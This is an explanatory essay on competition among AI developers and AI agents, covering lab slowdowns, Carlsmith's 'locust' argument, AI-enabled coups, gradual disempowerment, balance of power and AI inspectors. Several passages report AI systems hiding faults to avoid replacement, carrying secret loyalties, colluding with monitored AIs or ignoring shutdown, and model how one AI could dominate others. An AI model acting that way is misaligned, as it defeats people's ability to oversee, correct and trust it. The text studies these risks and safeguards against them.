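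Alexander thought that spare resources and physical limits restrain these traps. For example, an employer can't make people work all night for long because they collapse. Both restraints would be weaker for AI agents. He proposed a remedy he called a "Gardener", an entity devoted to human values and powerful enough to keep competition in check.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied the argument to AI companies in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023). A company that hands more decisions to AI may beat one that keeps people in charge, so even cautious managers face pressure to give up control. Hendrycks expected the AIs that spread this way to be more selfish and deceptive than their developers intended, since a model that hides its faults is less likely to be replaced.

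The economist Robin Hanson expects a similar process but minds it less. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he described an economy of emulations that compete until their wages barely cover the cost of running them. They work most of the time, yet he thinks most would find their lives worth living, as poor people usually have. He calls the present a "dream time", when people are rich enough to keep beliefs and habits that don't help their descendants multiply. Values have always changed, and few people today wish they had a medieval peasant's values.

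Hanson's emulations, however, start out as people, with human feelings. An AI agent may have no feelings, in which case the question of whether its life is worth living would not apply, however well it competed.

### Races that the racers would like to end

In a talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated two problems that he thinks Alexander's essay treats as one. One is negative-sum competition, which leaves all the rivals worse off than they would have been under some arrangement they could have agreed on. The other is competition in which good values lose even though nobody is wasting anything.

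An arms race is a typical negative-sum competition. Suppose two powers each have 100 units of resources and spend 40 on weapons. If each spent 10 instead, their chances of winning a war would be the same as before, and both would have 30 more units for other things. Both would like an agreement to do this, but each would need to know that the other was keeping it.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will help rivals make such agreements, but AI developers are finding this difficult so far. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming acceleration of AI to a runaway nuclear reaction and said "we must coordinate to slow down".

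On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

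The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*), though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this. Research continued during the delay, so most of the progress did too. If the estimate is right, Anthropic also gave up much less than six weeks of its research lead, although its next product may come out later.

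Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop better ones. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

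*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's latest model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from models of a process that nobody has yet observed, so they are best used to compare the measures with one another.

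A company might refuse to stop alone even if it thought the race was dangerous. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post supposed that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Under those assumptions, Anthropic would make the world less safe by stopping alone. All the companies could prefer a general slowdown if it raised the chance to 90%. But each may believe that it is the careful one, and so have the same reason not to stop first.

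Any agreement would also need a way to check that companies kept it. Another commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway, which outsiders can't easily check. Commenting on earlier slowdowns in September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

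OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, but point out that companies could cheat. For instance, a developer could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z, so it would predict ordinary text badly and could appear weaker than it was.

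There is also disagreement about what an agreement should require. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged that slowing down would put them at a competitive disadvantage. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making AI safe will take many years and the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

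Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. This gives rivals a reason to copy safety measures that recruits can see and care about. It does less to encourage precautions that only insiders know about, such as how carefully a company checks a model before using it in research.

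### Rivals that want the race

Agreement can't protect good values from a rival that likes what everyone else wants to avoid. Carlsmith explains this through the strategy-stealing assumption, named after a 2019 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The assumption is that agents with good values can copy any rival's strategy, and so have no built-in disadvantage. An AI that wants to make people happy and an AI that wants to make paper clips could gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they eventually did with them.

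Carlsmith's main counterexample is the "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose two agents are racing to a star 100 light years away, at half the speed of light. One of them could burn everything useful in its home system to travel 1% faster and arrive after 198 years instead of 200. A paper-clip maker would hate to waste so much material, so it would agree to a deal in which neither side does this. A locust would lose nothing it cares about by burning the system, so it has no reason to agree. The other agent can match the locust's speed only by destroying what it wanted the resources for.

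A locust might still accept a border if it expected to lose a war, but it would go on burning everything on its own side and would reach unclaimed stars first. If agents can easily defend what they already hold, locusts might take only part of the universe. If attack is easier than defence, nobody's share is safe, and everyone has to keep building weapons to keep up with agents that enjoy doing so.

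Carlsmith lists several less exotic ways in which good values might be a handicap:

- Good agents may refuse to lie or steal, which leaves those options to rivals.
- The most competitive strategy may itself cause suffering or require tyranny. Copying it would then destroy much of what a good agent wanted to protect.
- A good agent may have to protect fragile human bodies, while its rivals have only machines to defend.
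- Some agents may not mind if their successors want something else, so they save the cost of preventing it.
- Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others.
- Agents that reflect less can act sooner, even if they make mistakes that they would regret on reflection.

Only some of these need a very unusual rival. Many ordinary people and companies are willing to lie, and the sellers in the vending-machine tests deceived their suppliers without having unusual goals.

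Carlsmith admits that his argument is slightly unfair, because he can choose whichever rival would do best against good values. Such a rival can win only if somebody creates it or it evolves, and there are no true locusts today. But an agent doesn't have to be a complete locust to gain an advantage. One that values growth a little for its own sake may grow slightly faster than one that doesn't, and its successors may value growth even more.

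Carlsmith is also unsure how bad a world of locusts would be. They would need to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would have to be extremely intelligent and keep learning. If any mind that can model itself is conscious, locusts would be conscious. They might also form something like an ecosystem, with many changing strategies. He still thinks people shouldn't simply let unrestricted competition happen, because it could plausibly end very badly.

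### Whether competition made people kind

Billions of years of fierce competition in nature produced people who love their friends, which Millidge takes as evidence against the pessimists. A group that cooperates can defeat individuals who don't, so evolution favoured affection and loyalty. Anger helped people punish cheats, and even envy may have helped stop anyone from becoming too powerful. Cultures later turned these feelings into general ideas such as justice and charity.

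Millidge also doubts that competition would make everyone the same. Many species of plankton coexist even though they compete intensely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. One reason is that a successful type attracts specialised enemies. In the earlier example, the faster-growing type took over because its 1% advantage never changed. If the advantage shrank as the type spread and disappeared at 30% of the population, the type would stop spreading at that point.

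Evolution didn't make every animal kind, however. Millidge thinks that cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions, and that AI agents may not meet all of them:

| Condition | Why it helps | How AI agents might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | The others can join forces against a bully | One agent could pull far ahead by running more copies |
| Positive-sum dealings | Both sides gain by cooperating | An agent that wants only paper clips and one that wants only staplers may have little to trade |
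| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose later business | Agents could remember everything, but an instance that exists for one task has no reputation to protect |
| Limited computation | It's easier to follow a rule such as "don't steal" than to work out every case | A fast enough agent could calculate each time whether betrayal would pay |

Better memory could make AI agents more cooperative than people, but agents that can calculate without limit might cooperate without having anything a philosopher would call a value. Two such agents might never betray each other, but only because betrayal was never in their interest.

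Several commenters on the talk thought this would leave out what matters. One distinguished caring about a friend for her own sake from being friendly because it's useful. Habits that people keep only because they are useful can disappear quickly. The commenter had used one kind of appointment calendar for five years, then switched soon after somebody suggested a better one. An agent whose friendliness was such a habit would drop it as soon as it stopped being useful. Human friendship is sturdier because evolution made people want friends, whether or not they have worked out the benefits.

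Another commenter objected that AIs could develop trust, reputation and coalitions among themselves without extending any of these to people. Companies already have reputations and make agreements, but a world containing only companies would be dead. A third pointed out that humans became kind mainly to others of similar power, and that their treatment of other species is not encouraging. The same difference in power would separate people from advanced AIs.

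One defender of the talk conceded in a reply that competition doesn't always produce goodness, and that AIs might cooperate without involving humans. That leaves the more modest and better-supported claim that competition has produced good values at least once, among creatures who were roughly equal and needed each other.

Current AI models learn about kindness and justice from human writing and further training, and don't have to evolve these values in competition with other AIs. Millidge thinks this makes it easier to give them such values. This doesn't settle whether they would keep those values under competitive pressure.

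### Saving good values for later

An agent might keep its values by not letting them affect how it competes. Suppose two agents each earn 10% a year on their wealth. One reinvests everything, while the other spends a tenth of its income on music, so its wealth grows by only 9% a year. After a century, the first has about 2.5 times as much. If the second agent foresaw this, it could also reinvest everything for a century and then buy far more music than it had given up.

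If every agent planned this far ahead, competition would select for patience and skill and have little effect on what agents ultimately wanted. Long-lived agents with stable aims would find such planning easier than people do, since people die and their children may have different aims.

The plan works only if there is a safe time to start spending. If rivals keep growing, an agent that stops to enjoy its music will fall behind, so it has a reason to wait, and it will have the same reason next century. Stopping would be safe if every resource had an owner who could defend it with little effort, or if the rivals had an agreement they could enforce.

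Preserving values can also take time and effort. An agent that wants to preserve its values has to check that any more capable successor it builds shares them, while an agent that is happy for any successor to flourish can skip the checks. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small example of a developer giving up some speed for this kind of caution.

Suppose that checking whether successors keep their original values slows growth by 1% a generation, and that without checks 0.3% of successors lose those values in each generation. After 460 generations, the line that checks is only about a hundredth as large as the line that doesn't. About a quarter of the unchecked line still has the original values, so there are roughly 24 times as many agents with those values as there would have been with checks. But they would share the world with three times as many relatives with different values, some of which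 might grow faster.

With these numbers, checking preserves more of the original values only if it prevents a loss of more than about 1% a generation. Competition might therefore favour agents that guard their values fairly well but not perfectly. This would make permanent lock-in of any values, good or bad, less likely. But nobody could then expect an AI given good values to still have the same ones after competing for a million years.

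### Power over the competitors

If agents with good values can't win the competition or wait it out, someone may have to limit it. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require such limits, at least on locust-like agents. The rules might ban creating such agents, or restrict how fast agents can reproduce, build weapons or settle other stars.

Enforcing such rules would take a great deal of power. A ban on creating locusts is useless if somebody can secretly build one that grows too strong to stop, so the enforcers would have to watch everyone with enough chips to build one. They would also have to decide which agents were too much like locusts. An agent that put 99% of its income into growth might be a locust, or it might love music and be saving to spend more on it later. Carlsmith compares the enforcers to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because of a prophecy that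 one of them would overthrow him.

The enforcers could misuse their power or use it incompetently. Carlsmith worries about totalitarian rule, and about a world that stops learning because established groups suppress anything new, as guilds and monopolies have done. Selection could also continue among the enforcers, since officials or AI agents who were better at gaining influence would tend to rise. A civilisation that limited competition might also be unable to defend itself against one elsewhere that never had, although Carlsmith suspects that there may be no aliens close enough to matter.

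Whether an authority is worth the risk depends on how bad unrestricted competition would be. Suppose a world with a wise authority would be worth 90, and a world with an abusive one would be worth nothing. Someone who expects unrestricted competition to lead to a world worth 40 should want an authority only if it has more than a 44% chance of being wise. If they expect a world of locusts worth 5 instead, a 6% chance is enough.

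## Dispersed power: many AI powers or one authority

An authority strong enough to restrain every competitor is also strong enough to mistreat them. Long before AI, many political writers faced this problem and concluded that it was safest to divide power among rivals. Montesquieu, in *Spirit of Laws*, observed that anyone with power tends to abuse it until something stops him, so "power should be a check to power". If one person both makes the laws and carries them out, he can pass tyrannical laws and enforce them tyrannically. Many readers have thought Montesquieu wanted completely separate branches of government. Stewart describes the jurist Charles Eisenmann's reading, in which Montesquieu wanted branches that could block one another.

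Dividing power among several offices may not disperse it if the same group fills them all. Venice had different bodies for making laws, carrying them out and judging cases, but Montesquieu noted that their members all came from the same nobility, so they were almost a single power. Filling all three bodies with copies of one AI agent would be an even clearer example.

James Madison's essay *The Federalist 51* (1788) explains how to keep the branches of government independent. The members of each branch should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others, and shouldn't control their pay. Officials also need personal reasons to defend their own branch, so that ambition can "counteract ambition". Madison called these arrangements "auxiliary precautions" because he thought the main control on a government was its dependence on the people.

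Hume applied similar reasoning to states. In *Of the Balance of Power*, he described how Greek cities joined forces against whichever was strongest. Athens supported Thebes against Sparta until Thebes won a great victory, then immediately changed sides.

### Why rulers need people

These arguments assume, as Hume argued in another of his *Essays Moral, Political and Literary*, that the governed are always stronger than their governors, so even a military ruler depends on people's willingness to obey. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners who had tried to seize power gave up within three days, partly because soldiers wouldn't storm the Russian parliament.

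The same premise supports constitutional checks. A court's ruling against a president matters only if the police and the army follow it. Disloyalty also limits the size of empires, as it did for the pharaohs. Hume traced this disloyalty to the hired troops that rulers send to distant frontiers because nobles prefer to stay at court.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens largely because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. States that needed educated workers and motivated armies had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. "Rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue, need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. An AI workforce could make any state less dependent on its citizens in the same way, and could also include police who never refuse an order.

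### AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that persist when a government or military uses the systems. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

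A plot is easier to keep secret when it needs fewer people. If it needs 200 officers, and each has an independent 2% chance of exposing it, the plot's chance of staying secret is roughly 2%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, that chance rises to about 90%.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a cyber-attack on an automated army could disable it or give the attacker control of its weapons. Attackers might be foreign enemies, employees of the company that built the system, or politicians already in office.

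One reply is that AI systems could also refuse illegal orders. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems not to help with coups and to let outsiders check the systems for secret loyalties. This could work better than relying on officers' consciences, since every copy of a well-trained model would refuse the same order. But anyone who removed the refusal from one copy could install that version everywhere.

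Another reply is that a ruler building an automated army would still rely on people who could stop the project. But those people might not want to stop it. Each step could have good reasons, such as keeping soldiers out of danger or matching a rival country's drones, and officials might realise only later that nobody was left to refuse.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control without a coup. Suppose a government collects 100 units of tax, all from wages, and closing the schools would eventually cut its revenue by 30%, to 70 units. If it also collected 900 units from AI companies, closing the schools would cut its revenue by only 3%, so it would have much less reason to keep them open.

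States face the same competitive pressure as companies to hand decisions to AI. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI for advice on what laws to pass and how to write them. Citizens would find these laws harder to understand, and AI police could stop protests before they began. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but have less and less influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they may struggle to meet basic needs.

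In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson replies that people would still own the companies and hold the highest offices. If AIs don't own property, all the income they produce goes to human owners, and if they earn wages, governments can tax them. He therefore expects power to concentrate in a few people's hands unless the AIs are misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their developers and users didn't intend. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

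This is little comfort to most people, who own few shares and hold no high office. Davidson also tried to make the most convincing opposing case, which involves a lot of competition. In his scenario, about 20 leading developers and hundreds of smaller firms sell AIs that flatter their users and pursue some aims of their own. Customers come to prefer AIs that play down the danger, and the people who resist fall behind.

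Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out organised opposition. People who expect to lose their influence may strike, protest or elect governments that restrict AI, long before the technology is good enough to replace them. The objection is strongest for the early stages, while strikes still cost employers money. Norway also suggests that timing matters, since it was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one despite its government's large oil revenues. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its army and run its hospitals.

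### When weaker powers can stop the strongest

Suppose three powers have strengths of 40, 35 and 25. Any two of them outweigh the third, so none can safely attack another if the remaining one will step in. Now suppose the leader doubles its strength every year, while the others take two years to double theirs. The leader becomes stronger than the other two combined after about 14 months, and after two years it has 160 to their 120. The other two may be tempted to attack before it overtakes them.

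Rivals can fail to unite even when they have time to. Hume was puzzled that Rome's neighbours never formed a general alliance against it. They let it conquer them one after another, and some even helped. He found only one ruler, Hiero of Syracuse, who saw the danger clearly enough to send aid to Carthage while allied with Rome. Charette, in *David Hume's Balancing Act*, warns against reading Hume's essay as a universal theory of how states behave. AI agents might negotiate an alliance faster than ancient kings did, but the leader could also be faster to offer each rival a separate deal or a merger.

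Three things might keep the leader from pulling away.

**Diffusion of technology.** Rivals can copy a leader's methods or discover them independently. If the leader doubles its strength every D months, and each of n rivals reaches any given strength L months after the leader does, the rivals together outweigh it as long as

L < D × log₂ n.

Two rivals must therefore stay less than one doubling behind, and four must stay less than two doublings behind. If the doubling time is a year, two rivals can be six months behind and still meet this condition. If AI research cut the doubling time to three months, it would take at least five rivals to make up for the same delay. The gap of a few months between the leading American AI companies would matter more as progress sped up.

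If diminishing returns made the leader's strength level off at 100, the other two would overtake it within two years. Wu (2022) suggests in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* that a leading AI could hit such a bottleneck while others catch up. Nobody knows whether this would happen before the leader was strong enough to disable them.

Wu also points out that rivals usually need less time to find a way to resist the leader than the leader needs to dominate them. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but this didn't give it control of the world.

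If an attacker needs three times the strength of its target, the leader in the example has to wait about four years and four months, instead of 14 months, before it can defeat both rivals together. But if the rivals don't defend each other, it can start much sooner and defeat them one at a time, as Rome did in Hume's account. After two years the leader has 160, more than three times the weakest power's 50. If it takes over those 50 units without losses, it has 210, exactly three times the remaining power's 70.

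Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the same problem as a race between superintelligent AIs. The first to finish developing starts to prepare an attack on the others, which prepare defences as soon as they can. One AI ends up dominant if

attack time < lag + defence time.

If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3, a second AI that is 15 days behind the first will have its defence ready on day 18, and both survive. If the second AI is 60 days behind, it loses, however good its defence would have been. The length of the development process makes no difference, because both AIs have to go through it.

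Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect that attackers have the advantage in computer security when both sides invest little, since an attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender missed. With enough investment, the defender may find nearly all the flaws. The model assumes that the first AI wants to attack everybody, so it doesn't estimate how likely that is.

### Who a balance protects

A balance of power can protect the powers without protecting anyone else. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept a rough balance among themselves partly by dividing up Poland so that none of them gained too much on the others. By 1795 there was no Polish state left. If advanced AIs balanced one another in a similar way, people without power of their own could be in Poland's position.

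Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more hopeful, because small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. Whether people could do this depends on how evenly the AIs are matched. If three AI powers have strengths of 40, 35 and 22 and people have 3, any two AIs outweigh everyone else combined, so none of them needs people's help. If two AI powers have 49 and 48, people's 3 units decide which side is stronger, so both AIs have a reason to seek their support.

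Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that even then, humanity might become a "civilian casualty" if AI powers fought each other for a long time. Their preference for many powers depends on such wars being rare.

One argument for having many AI powers is about alignment. If each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values, then a single dominant AI has only a 10% chance of sharing them. With many AIs, about a tenth would share those values, which might be enough for people to survive. Among ten AIs, the chance that at least one shares them is 65%.

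That figure assumes the AIs turn out well or badly independently. If they are trained in similar ways on similar data, they may all turn out well or all turn out badly, in which case ten AIs would be no safer than one. An aligned minority could also lose to the rest, particularly if its values put it at a competitive disadvantage.

Madison considered two ways to protect a minority from a united majority. He thought a ruler independent of everybody would be a precarious protection, because the ruler might side with the majority or turn against both groups. He preferred a society with so many different interests that a majority would rarely unite for an unjust purpose. People might similarly be safer among AIs with many different aims, unless most of the AIs had the same reason to want people's land and energy.

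### The case for one authority and the case for many

Bostrom argues that a singleton could solve problems that independent powers can't, such as arms races. His 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* adds that if some future technology made it easy to destroy civilisation, even weak groups would be dangerous, and only very effective policing could stop them all.

The risk then depends heavily on the number of groups. If one authority controls such a technology and has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, the risk over a century is about 10%. If a hundred independent groups each have that same chance, the risk is nearly 10% in a single year. A balance of power wouldn't help, because strong rivals don't deter a group that wants to destroy everything or does so by accident.

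Allison Duettmann runs the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds research on decentralised technology. In *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, she argues that people have paid too little attention to the dangers of a single authority. Such an authority could lock in values that many people reject, or stagnate, as large institutions often do. Its power would attract ruthless people, who might be the most likely to reach the top. It would be a single point of failure, since an attacker who took it over would control everything. Many developers would probably test AI systems more thoroughly than one organisation would, and so be harder for a deceptive AI to fool.

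Duettmann also warns that nuclear powers might attack during the transition if they believed a rival was about to gain permanent control. Supporters of a world authority could accept this objection and still want one, provided it came from an agreement among the powers rather than a victory by one of them.

Duettmann also argues that single rulers have historically been associated with totalitarianism and even genocide, while divided institutions have done better. This evidence is relevant, but both kinds of government relied on human soldiers and officials. If AI replaces those people, a tyranny could become more stable than any in the past, and constitutional checks could become weaker. The historical record is therefore weaker evidence about an AI singleton, or about AI powers that check one another, than about human governments.

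She concedes that a world of many powers also has serious risks, including the spread of dangerous weapons and constant takeover attempts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise finds that neither concentrated nor widely spread AI is automatically safe, and puts more weight on whether people can hold the powerful to account and challenge their decisions.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed a way to reduce the risks of having many powers. Since 2023 he has urged people to speed up technologies that favour defence, such as secure software, vaccines and clean indoor air, and to make them widely available. This would make conquest harder. Unlike a balance of power, it can also protect bystanders, because an air filter works whether or not its owner has allies. But defence may not keep up in every field, and there is no comparable protection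 against nuclear weapons.

### A common authority with competition beneath it

A compromise would be an authority that only prevents violence and leaves everything else to competitors. It would have to stay stronger than anyone it might need to stop. If its strength stayed at 200 while one competitor's started at 10 and doubled every year, the competitor would overtake it in a little over four years. The authority would therefore need a share of the economy's growth, or the power to limit how large any competitor became. Competition under the authority would also have to last, since Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that concentrated economic power can lead to concentrated political power.

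It would also need limits that it couldn't remove. Otherwise, "preventing violence" could grow to include inspecting every chip, then banning research that might lead to weapons, then criticism that might lead to unrest. Duettmann mentions a security principle that might help, which is to give each part of a system only the access its task requires. seL4, a small program at the core of some secure computers, works this way, and mathematicians have proved that its parts stay isolated. An inspector built on this principle might check a data centre for weapons designs without being able to read its owner's letters. However, proving that software has this limit is easier than ensuring that nobody ever replaces the software.

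Perfect enforcement would be dangerous even if the authority kept to its task. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that AI enforcement could make civil disobedience impossible, obstruct legal reform, and give enormous power to whoever controls the enforcers. People have often changed bad laws by breaking them in public and persuading others that the punishment was unjust.

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes a broader mixture of competition and central rules. Public, private and open-source AI would compete, but all would be required to let humans override AI in high-stakes decisions. Independent oversight bodies could demand evidence, and AI systems' decision-making authority would expire unless renewed. Publicly owned AI infrastructure would keep governments and citizens from depending entirely on companies.

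Such rules need someone who can enforce them after soldiers and officials have lost their power to refuse. In January 2025, Buterin suggested building a similar power into large AI chips, which would stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week. The approval would cover all the chips or none, so no one could keep a favoured system running while shutting down its rivals. The plan would work only if nobody could make powerful chips without this control, and if the three bodies were too independent for one group to capture them all. A mistaken refusal could also shut down systems that hospitals or power grids relied on, so hospitals and grids would need another way to keep working.

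### Federations and AI inspectors

Montesquieu thought small republics could avoid conquest by forming a federation. If a usurper seized one member, the others could use their own forces to defeat him. In a federation of ten equal members, someone who took over three would still face seven. Madison saw a "double security" in the American version, because state and federal governments would watch each other and each would also have internal checks.

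A federation needs members with separate forces and the freedom to use them. It also depends on Montesquieu's assumption that a usurper cannot gain influence everywhere at once, which AI could make false. If every member used the same model to run its army, a usurper could take over all the armies on the same day with one hidden instruction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google handled 88% of companies' paid use of language models through APIs, so a fault in one of them could affect many customers at once. To guard against this, members of a federation would have to pay for different systems even when one was cheaper and better.

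AIs from different developers could also inspect one another. If one inspector misses 10% of dangerous behaviour, two inspectors with independent errors together miss 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, about the level in Kohli's tests, they miss 4.6%, so the second inspector is still worth having.

Madison's rules for human offices also apply well to AI inspectors. A developer shouldn't choose the AI that inspects its products or decide how much that AI's owner is paid. The inspector should be rewarded for finding real faults, because otherwise it may avoid effort or trade favours with the AI it is watching. Today's outside reviewers are less independent than this. METR, for example, relied on Anthropic for access to internal data and couldn't publish all of it.

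An inspector's alarm must also lead to action. If the inspector can only write reports, a developer in a race may ignore them, but if it can shut down a rival's AI, it may invent a danger as an excuse. Madison worried similarly that a president with an absolute veto might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. One remedy is to let any inspector pause a system for a few days, but make the pause permanent only if several other inspectors, from different developers and with no stake in the outcome, agree. People could also take part in that decision, but they would need enough time and independent advice to understand the evidence, and physical control over the power supply in case the AIs ignored the verdict.
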